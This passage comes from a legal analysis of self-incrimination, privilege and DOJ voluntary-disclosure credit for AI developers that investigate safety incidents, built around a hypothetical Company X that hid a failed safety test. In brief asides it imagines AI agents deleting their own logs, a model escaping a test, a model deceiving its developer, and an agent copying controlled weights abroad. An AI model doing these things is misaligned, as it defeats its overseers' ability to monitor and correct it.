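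Five years later, in *Wilson v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that an officer could not withhold company books to protect himself either, although he could still refuse to testify against himself. The Court extended the rule to labour unions in 1944 and to a three-person law firm in 1974. Unions do not owe their existence to the state, so the original reasoning did not apply to them. The Court reasoned instead that people who hold an organisation's records do so as its agents. A Department of Justice brief (2019) describes a trial judge applying the rule to limited liability companies, so a developer is unlikely to gain a privilege by choosing a different legal form.

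The leading modern decision is the Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell ran his business first in his own name and later through two small companies. His wife and mother were the other directors but had no real authority. When a grand jury demanded the companies' records, Braswell argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. He lost five to four, though the majority accepted that he could have made the argument if he had never incorporated.

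The majority in Braswell v. United States feared that guilty managers could block investigations of themselves and their companies if they could refuse to hand over company records. But it limited prosecutors to telling a jury that the company produced the records, not that Braswell personally delivered them. The jury may still infer from a defendant's senior position that he knew what the records contained. The Court left open whether the rule applies when a company has only one employee, since a jury would then know who produced the records.

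In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that a person should not lose a constitutional right by taking a job. He thought the government could give the employee limited immunity for the act of handing over the documents and still use them against the company. The majority replied that prosecutors would then have to prove that their other evidence against that employee had an independent source. A more recent article for the NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, goes further and argues that the basis for *Hale* is no longer valid. The argument has some force because the Supreme Court has since recognised that companies have other constitutional rights, including free speech. But the Court is unlikely to abandon the rule soon, because prosecutions of companies depend so heavily on company records.

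For an AI developer, those records include test transcripts, staff messages and the logs its AI agents write. An AI agent is not a natural person, so it has no privilege of its own.

### Handing over personal documents

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects an employee's personal papers more than it protects company records. However, in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not cover the contents of documents that someone wrote voluntarily, because the government did not compel the writing. An engineer's private diary can therefore be evidence even if it contains a confession.

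The act of handing over the diary may still be protected, because the engineer would in effect be stating that it exists, that she has it and that it is genuine. This argument did not help the taxpayers in *Fisher* because the government already knew that the papers existed and where they were, which lawyers call a "foregone conclusion".

The Supreme Court applied this protection in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). Webster Hubbell was in prison for fraud and tax evasion when prosecutors demanded 11 broad categories of documents. He claimed the privilege, received immunity and produced 13,120 pages, in which prosecutors found evidence for new tax and fraud charges. The Court held that the indictment had to be dismissed because the prosecutors had not known that the documents existed and had relied on Hubbell to identify and assemble them.

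An engineer could probably resist a demand for everything on her personal phone that relates to unsafe models, but not a demand for one particular message that investigators already knew she had. The result is less certain if she has left the company and kept work files, because appeals courts disagree about whether former employees still hold company documents as the company's agents. In a case on Justia, an employee accepted that the privilege against self-incrimination did not protect the contents of such files, and argued instead that it protected the act of producing them. Appeals courts also disagree about whether the government can make a suspect reveal a phone's passcode.

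### Answers given under immunity

Prosecutors can overcome a valid claim of privilege by obtaining an order that grants use immunity. Under federal law, they then cannot use the witness's answers, or anything derived from them, in a criminal case against that witness. The exceptions include prosecutions for perjury and false statements. A witness who still refuses to answer can go to jail for contempt.

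Giving a witness immunity can make it difficult to prosecute them later, because the government must prove that all its evidence came from sources independent of their testimony. In 1987, Oliver North, a former White House official, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. He was later convicted of three offences, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because trial witnesses might have drawn on his televised testimony. The congressional committees investigating OpenAI could create the same problem if they gave an executive immunity before prosecutors finished their work.

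Immunity granted by one government can also limit prosecutions by another. In *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors could not use testimony that a state had compelled under a grant of immunity, or evidence derived from that testimony. When several states and committees investigate the same developer, immunity granted by one could damage another's case.

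### Whether someone can refuse to make an incident report

SB 53 requires the developer to report a critical safety incident, and the developer cannot refuse because it has no privilege against self-incrimination. But a person has to write the report, and writing a new account is different from handing over an existing document. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union officer told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to incriminate himself by answering, even though he would have had to produce the books if he had them.

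An employee whose own conduct caused an incident may be unwilling to write the incident report for fear of self-incrimination, but this does not excuse the company from reporting. In *Kordel*, the Supreme Court said that a company must choose someone who can answer for it without incriminating themselves. A large developer can usually find someone to do this from logs and other records. The Court left open what should happen if nobody qualifies, which could matter for a very small company.

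A future law might require a named executive to sign the report personally. Whether that executive could refuse would depend on cases about compulsory reporting. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), a bootlegger argued that he did not have to file a tax return because it would reveal illegal income. Justice Holmes rejected this as an "extravagant" use of the privilege against self-incrimination. The man could have objected to particular questions on the form, but he still had to file it.

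In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that required people who took bets to register and pay a special tax. Nearly every state outlawed their business, and tax officials had to give prosecutors lists of those who paid. The Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence to a charge of failing to register, because the law singled out a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". The government suggested keeping the registration requirement but barring prosecutors from using the information. The justices declined because Congress had clearly wanted prosecutors to have it.

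The closest case on safety reporting is the Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971). California required drivers involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give their name and address. Byers allegedly caused an accident by overtaking another vehicle too closely, and then drove away. He argued that stopping would have helped convict him of the dangerous overtaking.

Five justices rejected the argument, but for different reasons. Four of them noted that the law covered millions of drivers, that driving is legal and that most accidents involve no crime. They compared the rule with laws that require industries to report the pollution they discharge. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that Byers faced a real risk of incriminating himself, but thought this alone did not make the privilege apply. He thought a court also had to consider why the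 government wanted the information, whether it could get the information without self-reporting, and how much people had to reveal. Although the law required Byers to identify himself, the state still had to prove that he had driven dangerously.

An AI incident report looks more like the accident report in *Byers* than the gambling registration in *Marchetti*. Training a powerful model is legal, reporting is meant to manage danger, and regulators often cannot learn of an incident inside a company unless someone reports it. Frontier developers are a far smaller group than drivers, but that does not necessarily make them a group suspected of crime.

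The main reason for doubt is Harlan's warning that a state could ask questions so detailed that its investigators would have little left to prove. SB 53 requires little detail, but a developer's reasons for treating an event as reportable could still be damaging. To report that a model deceived its developer, someone may have to state that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and prosecutors could later use that statement to prove what the company knew. But the developer would not be reporting that any employee had committed a crime. A compulsory form that required answers about who knew of a defect before release, and why they went ahead, would be much closer to *Marchetti*.

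The government could also rely on the required-records rule in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Wartime price controls required a fruit and vegetable wholesaler to keep his usual sales records, and the Supreme Court held that he could not use the privilege to withhold them. In *Marchetti*, the justices identified three elements of the rule:

- The records are of a kind the person has customarily kept.
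- They have "public aspects".
- The government requires them for a regulatory purpose in an area that is not mainly concerned with crime.

Safety test records probably satisfy all three requirements if a law requires developers to keep them. An incident report is less customary because staff write it specially for the authority. A filing requirement alone would not take the report outside the rule, because the Supreme Court saw no meaningful difference between keeping records for inspection and sending them in. But in *Grosso v. United States* (1968), the Court doubted that gamblers' monthly returns could qualify as summaries of their daily records, partly because it was unclear that the gamblers had customarily kept such records. SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use are easier to defend, as long as they draw on assessments the developer already makes.

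A court would therefore probably enforce SB 53's current reporting duty even against an individual who claimed the privilege. In *Hubbell*, the Supreme Court cited *Byers* and *Shapiro* as examples of regulatory duties that people must obey even when doing so produces incriminating evidence. The privilege also does not permit lying. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Court held that the federal false-statements law covers even a simple denial of guilt.

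### Environmental reports that prosecutors may not use

Some environmental laws give people who report an accident more protection than the Constitution requires. Under the Superfund law (U.S. Code, *Designation of additional hazardous substances*), a person in charge of a ship or facility must immediately report a significant release of a hazardous substance. Failing to report can lead to three years in prison, or five for a repeat offence. Prosecutors may not use the notice against the person in a criminal case, "except a prosecution for perjury or for giving a false statement". The Clean Water Act's clause on reporting spills (U.S. Code, *Oil and hazardous substance liability*) contains the same exception. A third law (U.S. Code, *Requirement to notify Coast Guard of release of objects*) has a similar clause for people who report objects obstructing navigable waters.

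The clauses differ in whom they protect and whether they also bar evidence that investigators find by following up the notice.

| Law | Whom the clause protects | Evidence found by using the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Superfund law | "Any such person" in charge | Barred |
| Clean Water Act, before 1990 | "Any such person" in charge | Barred |
| Clean Water Act, now | Only a "natural person" in charge | Not mentioned |
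| Coast Guard notice of obstructions | Only an individual | Not mentioned |

A law that gives immunity to a "person" who reports a spill can also protect a company. Mobil Oil relied on the older version of the Clean Water Act's immunity clause when the government prosecuted it under another law after a spill. The government argued that the immunity did not extend to a corporate owner, according to the court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), but the appeals court sided with Mobil. Congress later limited that clause to natural persons, though the Superfund clause still has the wider wording. A company that reports a chemical release may therefore have statutory protection that it could not claim under the Fifth Amendment.

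The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill tested how far such a clause protects someone who reports. The tanker's captain, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed the Coast Guard that the ship was aground and leaking oil. A jury later convicted him of negligently discharging oil. An Alaska appeals court overturned the conviction because the evidence came from his report, but the state's highest court disagreed. It held that prosecutors could use evidence they would inevitably have found without the report, and a leaking tanker stuck on a reef was easy to see. An AI incident may be much less visible. If a model escaped from a test and harmed nobody, prosecutors could struggle to show that they would have discovered it without the developer's notice. This would be easier in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim itself reported.

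SB 53 has no comparable clause, although California has used the idea elsewhere. The justices in *Byers* noted that the state restricts how drivers' compulsory reports of accidents causing injury or death can be used. Whether AI laws should have a similar restriction depends largely on how much more people would report under one.

### What silence costs in a civil case

The privilege against self-incrimination protects people from criminal punishment, so a person cannot refuse to answer only out of fear of a civil penalty. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator in Oklahoma had reported a spill into a creek, as the Clean Water Act required. The Coast Guard used the report to fine him $500, which a judge later reduced to $250. The Supreme Court held that the fine was not a criminal punishment, so using his report did not violate the privilege.

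Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because he thought the penalty was meant to punish, and he noted that the law required a penalty for every spill. His objection would have more force against SB 53's much larger maximum penalty. But the majority required the "clearest proof" that a penalty was criminal if Congress had labelled it civil, and a court would probably accept California's civil label too.

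Someone who faces a real risk of prosecution can refuse to answer questions in a civil case, but may be more likely to lose it as a result. A jury in a criminal trial may not treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt, but the Supreme Court allowed prison officials to hold an inmate's silence against him at a disciplinary hearing in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976). The officials had accused Nicholas Palmigiano of inciting a disturbance and told him that he could remain silent, but that his silence could be used against him. The Court observed that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid such adverse inferences against parties in civil cases who refuse to testify in response to evidence against them.

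Federal courts generally require other evidence before allowing an adverse inference from silence, and the prison officials in *Baxter* had some. Suppose an email shows that an executive received the results of a failed safety test. If he refuses to say whether he read them, a jury in a federal civil case could conclude that he did. Some federal courts also let a jury draw an inference against a company from an employee's silence, particularly if the company's and employee's interests are closely aligned. This gives a developer a reason to want its executives to talk, even if their own lawyers advise them not to.

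California protects people more, because its evidence code forbids judges and juries from drawing any inference from a valid claim of privilege, including in civil cases. The rule should apply to the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is in a California court. But an executive who refused to answer questions before trial might lose the chance to testify later, because judges can stop a witness from using the privilege to surprise the other side.

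People can also lose the privilege against self-incrimination by not claiming it. The officers in *Kordel* answered the regulator's questions and could not object afterwards. Mitchell and Kane warn that lawyers who usually handle civil cases may accidentally give up a client's protection against prosecution this way.

### When a company questions its own staff

The Fifth Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. A company can usually tell an engineer to answer its lawyers' questions or lose her job, and prosecutors can use her answers if the company passes them on. The company's pressure becomes a constitutional problem if the government is responsible for it.

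In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), state officials investigating police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets warned them that they would lose their jobs if they refused to answer. The Supreme Court held that the officers had no free choice, and that prosecutors could not use their answers against them.

A federal judge applied this rule to a private company in *United States v. Connolly* (2019). US authorities suspected Deutsche Bank traders of manipulating a benchmark interest rate. At the authorities' request, the bank's lawyers investigated for about five years, taking direction on whom to interview and reporting back regularly. One trader, Gavin Black, would have lost his job for refusing an interview. Judge Colleen McMahon found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank and had therefore compelled Black's answers. She let his conviction stand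 because prosecutors had not used those answers against him. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2022 for other reasons and did not rule on the interviews.

*Connolly* is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts, but its principle matters for AI cases because authorities may rely heavily on a developer's own investigators, who understand the developer's systems better than the authorities do. An authority can ask a company for the results of its investigation. But if the authority chooses which engineers the company questions, knowing that those who refuse will be fired, it may make their answers unusable. Prosecutors can reduce this risk by interviewing important witnesses themselves and leaving disciplinary decisions to the company.

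Before interviewing an employee, a company's lawyers normally give an "Upjohn warning", named after *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). They explain that they represent the company, not the employee, and that the company controls whether the conversation stays confidential. The company can later give the employee's answers to prosecutors, even if the employee objects.

If a company's lawyers are vague when they warn an employee that they represent the company, the warning can lead to a dispute. William Ruehle, the finance chief of the chipmaker Broadcom, spoke to company lawyers who were also representing him personally in related lawsuits, and later said he did not remember a warning. A trial judge excluded his statements, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2009 because he had known the company would pass the information to its auditors. Lying to a company's lawyers can also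 be a crime if the employee expects them to repeat the lie to the government. Executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2004 after doing this.

### Legal privilege over investigations and test results

A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, but it has attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn*, a drug company's lawyers had sent managers questionnaires about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege could cover communications with employees at any level, reasoning that junior staff often have the information a lawyer needs.

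Attorney-client privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. An engineer can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about a failed safety test, but she cannot use the privilege to avoid saying whether the test failed. The work-product doctrine separately protects material that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect litigation. It protects the lawyers' opinions and strategy most strongly, but the other side can sometimes obtain factual material if it has a substantial need and no reasonable alternative.

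Routine safety tests are unlikely to qualify under either rule. A developer runs them to decide how to build and release its models, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks anyway. Sending a copy to a lawyer does not make an ordinary test confidential. The federal appeals court that covers California asks whether the primary purpose of a communication was to give or receive legal advice. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has been more generous to companies and protects an internal investigation if legal advice was one of its significant purposes.

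Investigations after an incident are harder to classify as protected or unprotected from disclosure. After Capital One, a US bank, suffered a large data breach in 2019, its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, would have needed such a report without a lawsuit, and had shared it with regulators and about 50 employees. In an earlier case, the retailer Target had protected much of a breach investigation by having one team advise its lawyers while another handled the ordinary technical response.

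An AI developer could use the same arrangement, but investigators could still obtain the technical team's findings. Legal privilege also does not protect advice used to commit a crime or fraud. If prosecutors persuade a judge that executives consulted a lawyer in order to mislead a regulator, the judge can order disclosure of those conversations, even if the lawyer did not know about the plan. Companies sometimes waive privilege to seek credit for cooperation, which can also expose the material to other claimants.

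### The right to silence in Europe

European law gives companies slightly more protection and can give individuals considerably more. Ernest Saunders, the chief executive of the brewer Guinness, was suspected of joining an illegal scheme to support its share price during a takeover. British law required him to answer government inspectors' questions, and prosecutors later read his answers to the jury that convicted him. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that using the answers this way made his trial unfair, though it did not object to the inspectors' questioning. Britain has since restricted the use of compelled answers in criminal trials under many of its regulatory laws.

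The right against self-incrimination in *Saunders* does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents police seize under a warrant. A European engineer, like an American one, therefore could not keep existing test logs from investigators. English law, unlike US law, allows companies to claim the privilege against self-incrimination, although Parliament has removed it in many regulatory investigations.

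EU law gives companies a narrower right. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemical company objected to questions from the European Commission about a suspected cartel. The EU's highest court held that the Commission may require a company to provide documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help prove the case against it, but may not force it to admit the infringement. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could ask a developer what a test showed and who received the result, but could not make it say that it had knowingly broken the law.

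Individuals have a wider right to silence than companies. Consob, the Italian financial regulator, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the EU's highest court held that regulators may not penalise people for refusing to give answers that could expose them to criminal liability or to administrative penalties of a criminal nature. The right does not justify delaying tactics or refusing to attend a hearing.

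Under *Ward*, an American who risks only a civil fine generally cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination, whereas a European may be able to if the fine is severe enough and meant to punish. The European privilege for legal advice, however, is narrower in one respect. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. If the Commission takes the same approach to AI, a developer would need independent lawyers for its most sensitive advice.

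### Company X's engineer, manager and report

Company X's engineer ran the test that showed the safeguard failing, and sent the result to the manager who approved the release. Her test records belong to the company, so she cannot refuse to produce them if she is responsible for keeping them. She may have little to fear from testifying about the test, because she did not decide to release the model. If she claims the privilege against self-incrimination anyway, a judge may find that she faces no real danger and order her to answer. Prosecutors could instead give her immunity, which might be worthwhile if they need her evidence against the manager.

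Her position would be much more dangerous if she had also helped write the incident report. She should then get her own lawyer before speaking to the company's. A civil investigator is unlikely to explain her rights. Under the New Mexico Attorney General's policy, for instance, civil staff asked about self-incrimination should decline to give advice and say that the person may consult a private lawyer.

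The manager has stronger grounds for silence. Admitting that he had read the result before approving the release would give prosecutors evidence of knowledge, which is often the hardest part of their case. But he cannot stop the company from handing over his work emails, and a jury could infer from his position that he knew what they said. He also has to decide early whether to speak, because a witness who admits an incriminating fact under oath usually cannot then refuse to give the details. His silence could count against him in a federal civil case but not in a California court. In either case, Company X could dismiss him for refusing to speak to its lawyers.

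Someone other than the engineer or the manager, such as a safety officer who took no part in the release, should write the incident report from the logs. Company X must report the event if it qualifies as a critical safety incident, even if both employees refuse to help. It must also give investigators the test result when they lawfully demand it. It can probably withhold its lawyers' notes of interviews with the two employees.

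The earlier drafts of the report are likely to cause the biggest dispute. They could show who removed the failed test, and Company X may argue that they are privileged because its lawyers reviewed them. Drafts that staff exchanged among themselves for business reasons would have little protection. A draft sent to a lawyer for advice on what the law required might be privileged, unless prosecutors could show that the executives sought that advice to help hide the test.

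## Earning credit by disclosing and cooperating

Company X could tell prosecutors the full story before they ask for it, rather than spend years fighting over the drafts of its incident report. Under its Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) of March 10, 2026, the US Justice Department rewards companies that come forward. The policy covers all corporate crime except antitrust offences, which have their own leniency program. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the CEP replaced the separate policies of the department's divisions and the 93 US Attorneys' offices. It closely follows the Criminal Division's May 2025 version.

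### How prosecutors decide what a company has earned

Prosecutors first ask whether the company qualifies for a declination, a decision not to charge it. If it doesn't, they ask whether it came close enough for the "near miss" tier. The table follows the Justice Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*.

| Tier | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declination | The company voluntarily disclosed the misconduct, fully cooperated and fixed the problem in good time, and there are no aggravating circumstances | No charge, but the company gives up its gains and compensates victims |
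| Near miss | The company fully cooperated and fixed the problem, but its good-faith report fell short of the definition of voluntary disclosure, or aggravating circumstances justify a criminal settlement | Normally a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the recommended range |
| All other cases | The company meets neither set of conditions | Prosecutors choose the type and length of settlement and whether to require a monitor; they can cut the fine by at most 50 percent |

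In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the company accepts terms and prosecutors file no charge with a court. A monitor is an outsider who checks whether the company keeps its promises.

A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it passes five tests, which the National Law Review's *The DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes from the policy:

- The company discloses the misconduct in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department.
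- The department does not already know of it.
- The company had no existing obligation to disclose it to the department.
- No government investigation or public exposure is imminent.
- The company comes forward reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct, and can prove that it did.

Aggravating circumstances include a particularly serious offence, misconduct that was egregious or widespread within the company, severe harm, and a criminal record. The 2026 policy is stricter about past offences than the 2025 version. It counts any criminal case against the company in the previous five years, and older cases if the misconduct was similar. Prosecutors may still decline to charge a company if its cooperation and remediation outweigh the aggravating circumstances.

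Under the Justice Department's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a company starts with no cooperation credit and has to earn it. To cooperate fully, it must volunteer relevant facts, say where each one came from, and identify everyone involved, whatever their rank. It must also make its staff available for interviews, subject to their right to silence. It does not have to give up attorney-client privilege, but Company X would still have to tell prosecutors what its lawyers' interviews revealed about the failed test.

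To fix the problem, a company must find the root cause, discipline those responsible (including supervisors), and prevent the improper deletion of business records. A developer whose AI agents can delete their own logs would probably have to remove that ability.

Prosecutors may also ask a company to postpone interviewing a witness so that the company's investigation does not disrupt theirs. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) quotes a note added that year, under which companies may carry out their other legal duties but are expected to warn prosecutors first if doing so might interfere with the prosecutors' investigation. A developer with 24 hours to report an imminent danger under SB 53 would have very little time to give that warning.

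If an employee reaches the Justice Department first, the company can still qualify for a declination if the employee also reported the problem internally and the company then discloses it as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report. The 2025 version required only that the company disclose within 120 days. The Justice Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* ties this exception to a program that pays whistleblowers for information about certain kinds of corporate crime, such as fraud in government contracts. The exception might cover an engineer's tip that her employer lied about a safeguard to win a federal contract, but probably not a tip that the company had broken SB 53.

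### The first cases under the policy

Balt SAS, a French maker of medical devices, received the first declination on March 19, 2026. The Justice Department alleged that people working for Balt had bribed a doctor at a French public hospital to buy its products. Balt reported the scheme before finishing its own investigation, disciplined staff and gave up about $1.2 million. It also settled with French prosecutors. A grand jury indicted two men, an executive at Balt's US subsidiary and a consultant.

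The German manufacturer Robert Bosch followed in June. Two of its subsidiaries had sold more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US export licences. Bosch told prosecutors and the Commerce Department before it had finished investigating. It denied acting willfully, which is required for a crime. The Justice Department (2026) declined to prosecute but required Bosch to give up $11.4 million in profits. It cited the Commerce Department's civil penalty of about $36 million as one reason for its decision. An AI developer could similarly come forward without admitting a crime.

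In July, the department declined to charge Campus Eye Management, which ran the billing for an eye-care practice, in a case involving healthcare fraud and kickbacks (A&O Shearman's *DOJ Declines To Prosecute Optometry Company Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026)). The company had disclosed the misconduct and agreed to repay those affected, according to Benesch's *DOJ Announces First Healthcare Fraud Declination* (2026).

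The first near miss came on October 27. Staff at the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American networking company, had hidden that some of its equipment was going to a missile manufacturer. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company investigated after a whistleblower raised concerns in April 2022, then reopened the investigation when it received more allegations. It was still investigating in October when a journalist called with evidence of possible willful misconduct. Extreme told the Justice Department a few days before the journalist's article appeared.

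Prosecutors decided this was too late for a declination, but they gave Extreme credit for its earlier efforts to investigate. It paid a criminal fine of about $488,000, forfeited the same amount and avoided a monitor. The agreement lasts three years, although the policy provides for a term of less than three.

### Whether an AI incident report counts as voluntary

Frontier developers must report serious incidents by law, but on a literal reading of the policy, even a developer covered by both SB 53 and the EU AI Act can still make a voluntary disclosure to prosecutors. The policy denies credit for voluntary disclosure only to companies that already had to disclose the misconduct to the Justice Department, and neither law generally requires that. SB 53 reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and EU AI Act reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

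A 2023 policy for US Attorneys' offices, which the CEP replaced, gave no credit for disclosures that a regulation or contract already required. Some prosecutors might still apply that broader exclusion, and none of the four cases tested it.

Where the developer sends its report is a bigger problem. According to a footnote in the policy, disclosures made only to federal regulators, states or civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify", though prosecutors may accept one made in good faith if the circumstances justify it. The footnote does not mention foreign authorities, so a developer that reported only to the European Commission would have an even weaker claim.

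An incident report may also contain too little to earn credit. SB 53 requires few details, but the policy rewards a company for disclosing misconduct. A report that a model had escaped from a test would not reveal that managers had ignored earlier escapes. Company X's report left out the failed test, so it would not earn credit wherever the company sent it.

The policy does not make clear which tier applies to a developer that sends an honest SB 53 report only to California. The near-miss tier covers a company that reported "in good faith" but did not meet the definition, which could include a company that reported to a state. But the policy's flowchart includes the question of whether the company reported to the Justice Department. Under the 2026 version, the text prevails over the flowchart, which helps the developer. If prosecutors still decided that a report to California did not qualify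 for the near-miss tier, the case would fall into the third tier, though they could count the report as cooperation.

A developer that suspects a crime should therefore tell prosecutors separately, and it is safest to do so on the same day it reports the incident to California. If California passed the report to the federal government first, the Justice Department might already know of the misconduct when the developer called, and the developer could lose its chance of a declination.

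When an incident threatens someone's life, one report may satisfy both SB 53 and the Justice Department's disclosure policy. SB 53 allows the 24-hour report to go to a law enforcement agency, and the developer could choose the FBI, which is part of the department. If the report included the misconduct, the developer could argue that it also met the policy's requirement, because the policy accepts a disclosure made to one part of the department that later reaches the right prosecutors. The developer could add that the disclosure was still voluntary, since SB 53 did not require it to choose the FBI. That argument would fail if a future federal law required reports to go to the FBI.

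Even a perfect disclosure might not earn a declination after a serious AI incident. Most of SB 53's reporting categories apply only when harm has occurred, and severe harm is an aggravating circumstance under the policy. The incidents developers must report are therefore often those where a declination is least certain. In the worst cases, prosecutors could also refuse a non-prosecution agreement.

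Developers do not need to report every incident to prosecutors. If an agent did something nobody intended or could have expected, there may be no crime to disclose. WilmerHale also warns that a company may reveal conduct the government would never have discovered, and give up a reasonable defence in return for a "near miss" resolution and a large fine. Before deciding whether to disclose, the company's lawyers should look for signs of deliberate wrongdoing, such as a deleted log or an order to keep quiet. These decisions affect what regulators learn about safety as well as what prosecutors do.

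### What Company X might pay

Suppose new managers at Company X find the missing test result and go to the Justice Department a few days before a newspaper publishes the story. Like Extreme, the company would probably be too late for a declination but might qualify as a near miss. If the case concerned fraud on its customers, prosecutors would calculate the fine from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which recommend ranges for federal sentences.

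The calculation starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly caused, and a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence. If Company X made a profit of $20 million from customers who paid for the promised safeguard, and the other two amounts are lower, its base fine is $20 million.

The guidelines then give the company a culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points. Company X gets 4 more if it has at least 1,000 employees and a senior executive took part in the offence. It loses 2 for cooperating fully and accepting responsibility, so its score is 7. For that score, the guidelines multiply the base fine by 1.4 and 2.8 to find the range:

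- Low end: $20 million × 1.4 = $28 million
- High end: $20 million × 2.8 = $56 million

The near-miss reduction applies to the low end of the fine range, so a 50 percent cut leaves a fine of $14 million and a 75 percent cut leaves $7 million.

If Company X reports promptly, before exposure is imminent, and then cooperates, it loses 5 points instead of 2. The guidelines give this credit for a report to "appropriate governmental authorities", so a report to a regulator might earn it even if that report would not count as voluntary under the CEP.

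| What Company X does | Score | Recommended range | Likely fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses in time, with no aggravating circumstances | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| Discloses in time, but the harm is too severe for a declination | 4 | $16–32 million | $4–8 million |
| Discloses just before the story appears | 7 | $28–56 million | $7–14 million |
| Never discloses, but fully cooperates once caught | 7 | $28–56 million | $14–28 million |
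| Never discloses or cooperates, and is convicted at trial | 9 | $36–72 million | $36–72 million |

In every case, Company X would probably also have to give up the $20 million, either by repaying customers or by forfeiting it to the government. The highest fines in the table may not be possible, because the legal maximum for a single fraud count would be about $40 million, twice the gain. The guidelines' formula also does not cover some crimes, such as export-control offences.

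A late disclosure might not save a company much money. If prosecutors gave Company X the minimum near-miss reduction, it would pay $14 million, the same as a company that never came forward but received the largest reduction available to such companies. The 2025 version guaranteed a 75 percent cut, so Company X would have paid $7 million. Even with the minimum reduction, Company X would still benefit from the presumption of a short NPA without a monitor. For a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, avoiding a conviction may matter more than the fine, especially if it sells to the federal government.

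### How civil authorities give credit

A company that settles with prosecutors may still face a regulator with different rules on credit. The SEC has used the same basic approach since 2001, when it decided not to act against Seaboard, a food and shipping company. A controller at one of Seaboard's subsidiaries had falsified its accounts. Within about a week of learning this, Seaboard hired outside lawyers, dismissed the controller and two others, and told the public and the SEC.

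In its report on the case, the SEC listed questions about whether the company had policed itself before the misconduct, reported it promptly and fully, fixed the problem, and cooperated. These "Seaboard factors" do not exclude a disclosure just because the law required it, but they also do not guarantee any particular discount. In February 2026 the SEC updated its enforcement manual for the first time since 2017 and added detailed guidance on earning credit.

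Export-control and sanctions regulators offer more definite reductions. Under the Commerce Department's guidelines, voluntarily disclosing an export violation can cut a company's starting penalty by half or more. Since 2024, deliberately not disclosing a significant violation has counted against a company. If an AI agent copied controlled model weights to a server abroad, a prompt report could reduce the developer's civil penalty.

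Two authorities can judge the same disclosure differently. Prosecutors thought Extreme had come forward too late, but the Treasury Department's sanctions office treated its disclosure as voluntary. According to Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, the office started from a penalty of about $1.7 million and reduced it by 10 percent. In a serious case like Extreme's, the office's guidelines set the starting penalty at half the legal maximum if the company disclosed voluntarily, so without that credit the starting penalty would have been about $3.4 million. The office mainly considers whether the government already knew of the violation, so a disclosure made after a journalist calls may still count as voluntary.

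EPA is stricter about how a company finds its violations. It can waive the punitive part of a civil penalty for a company that discovers a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. But violations found through legally required monitoring do not qualify. An AI regulator that copied this rule might give no credit for failures that developers find in mandatory safety tests.

State attorneys general have no common policy on crediting disclosure and cooperation. California's SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation and does not mention cooperation, so a developer would have to negotiate credit in a settlement or ask a judge to consider it. California's attorney general could reasonably seek a smaller penalty from a developer that volunteered its internal test results than from one that produced only blog posts in response to a subpoena. Texas gives companies more certainty.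 Its 2025 AI law normally requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and a company may have a defence if it found the violation through its own adversarial testing.

A developer therefore cannot assume that one disclosure will earn credit with every authority, and a promise from one authority does not bind the others. California could still seek a full penalty from a company that federal prosecutors had decided not to charge.

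### Whether the credit is justified

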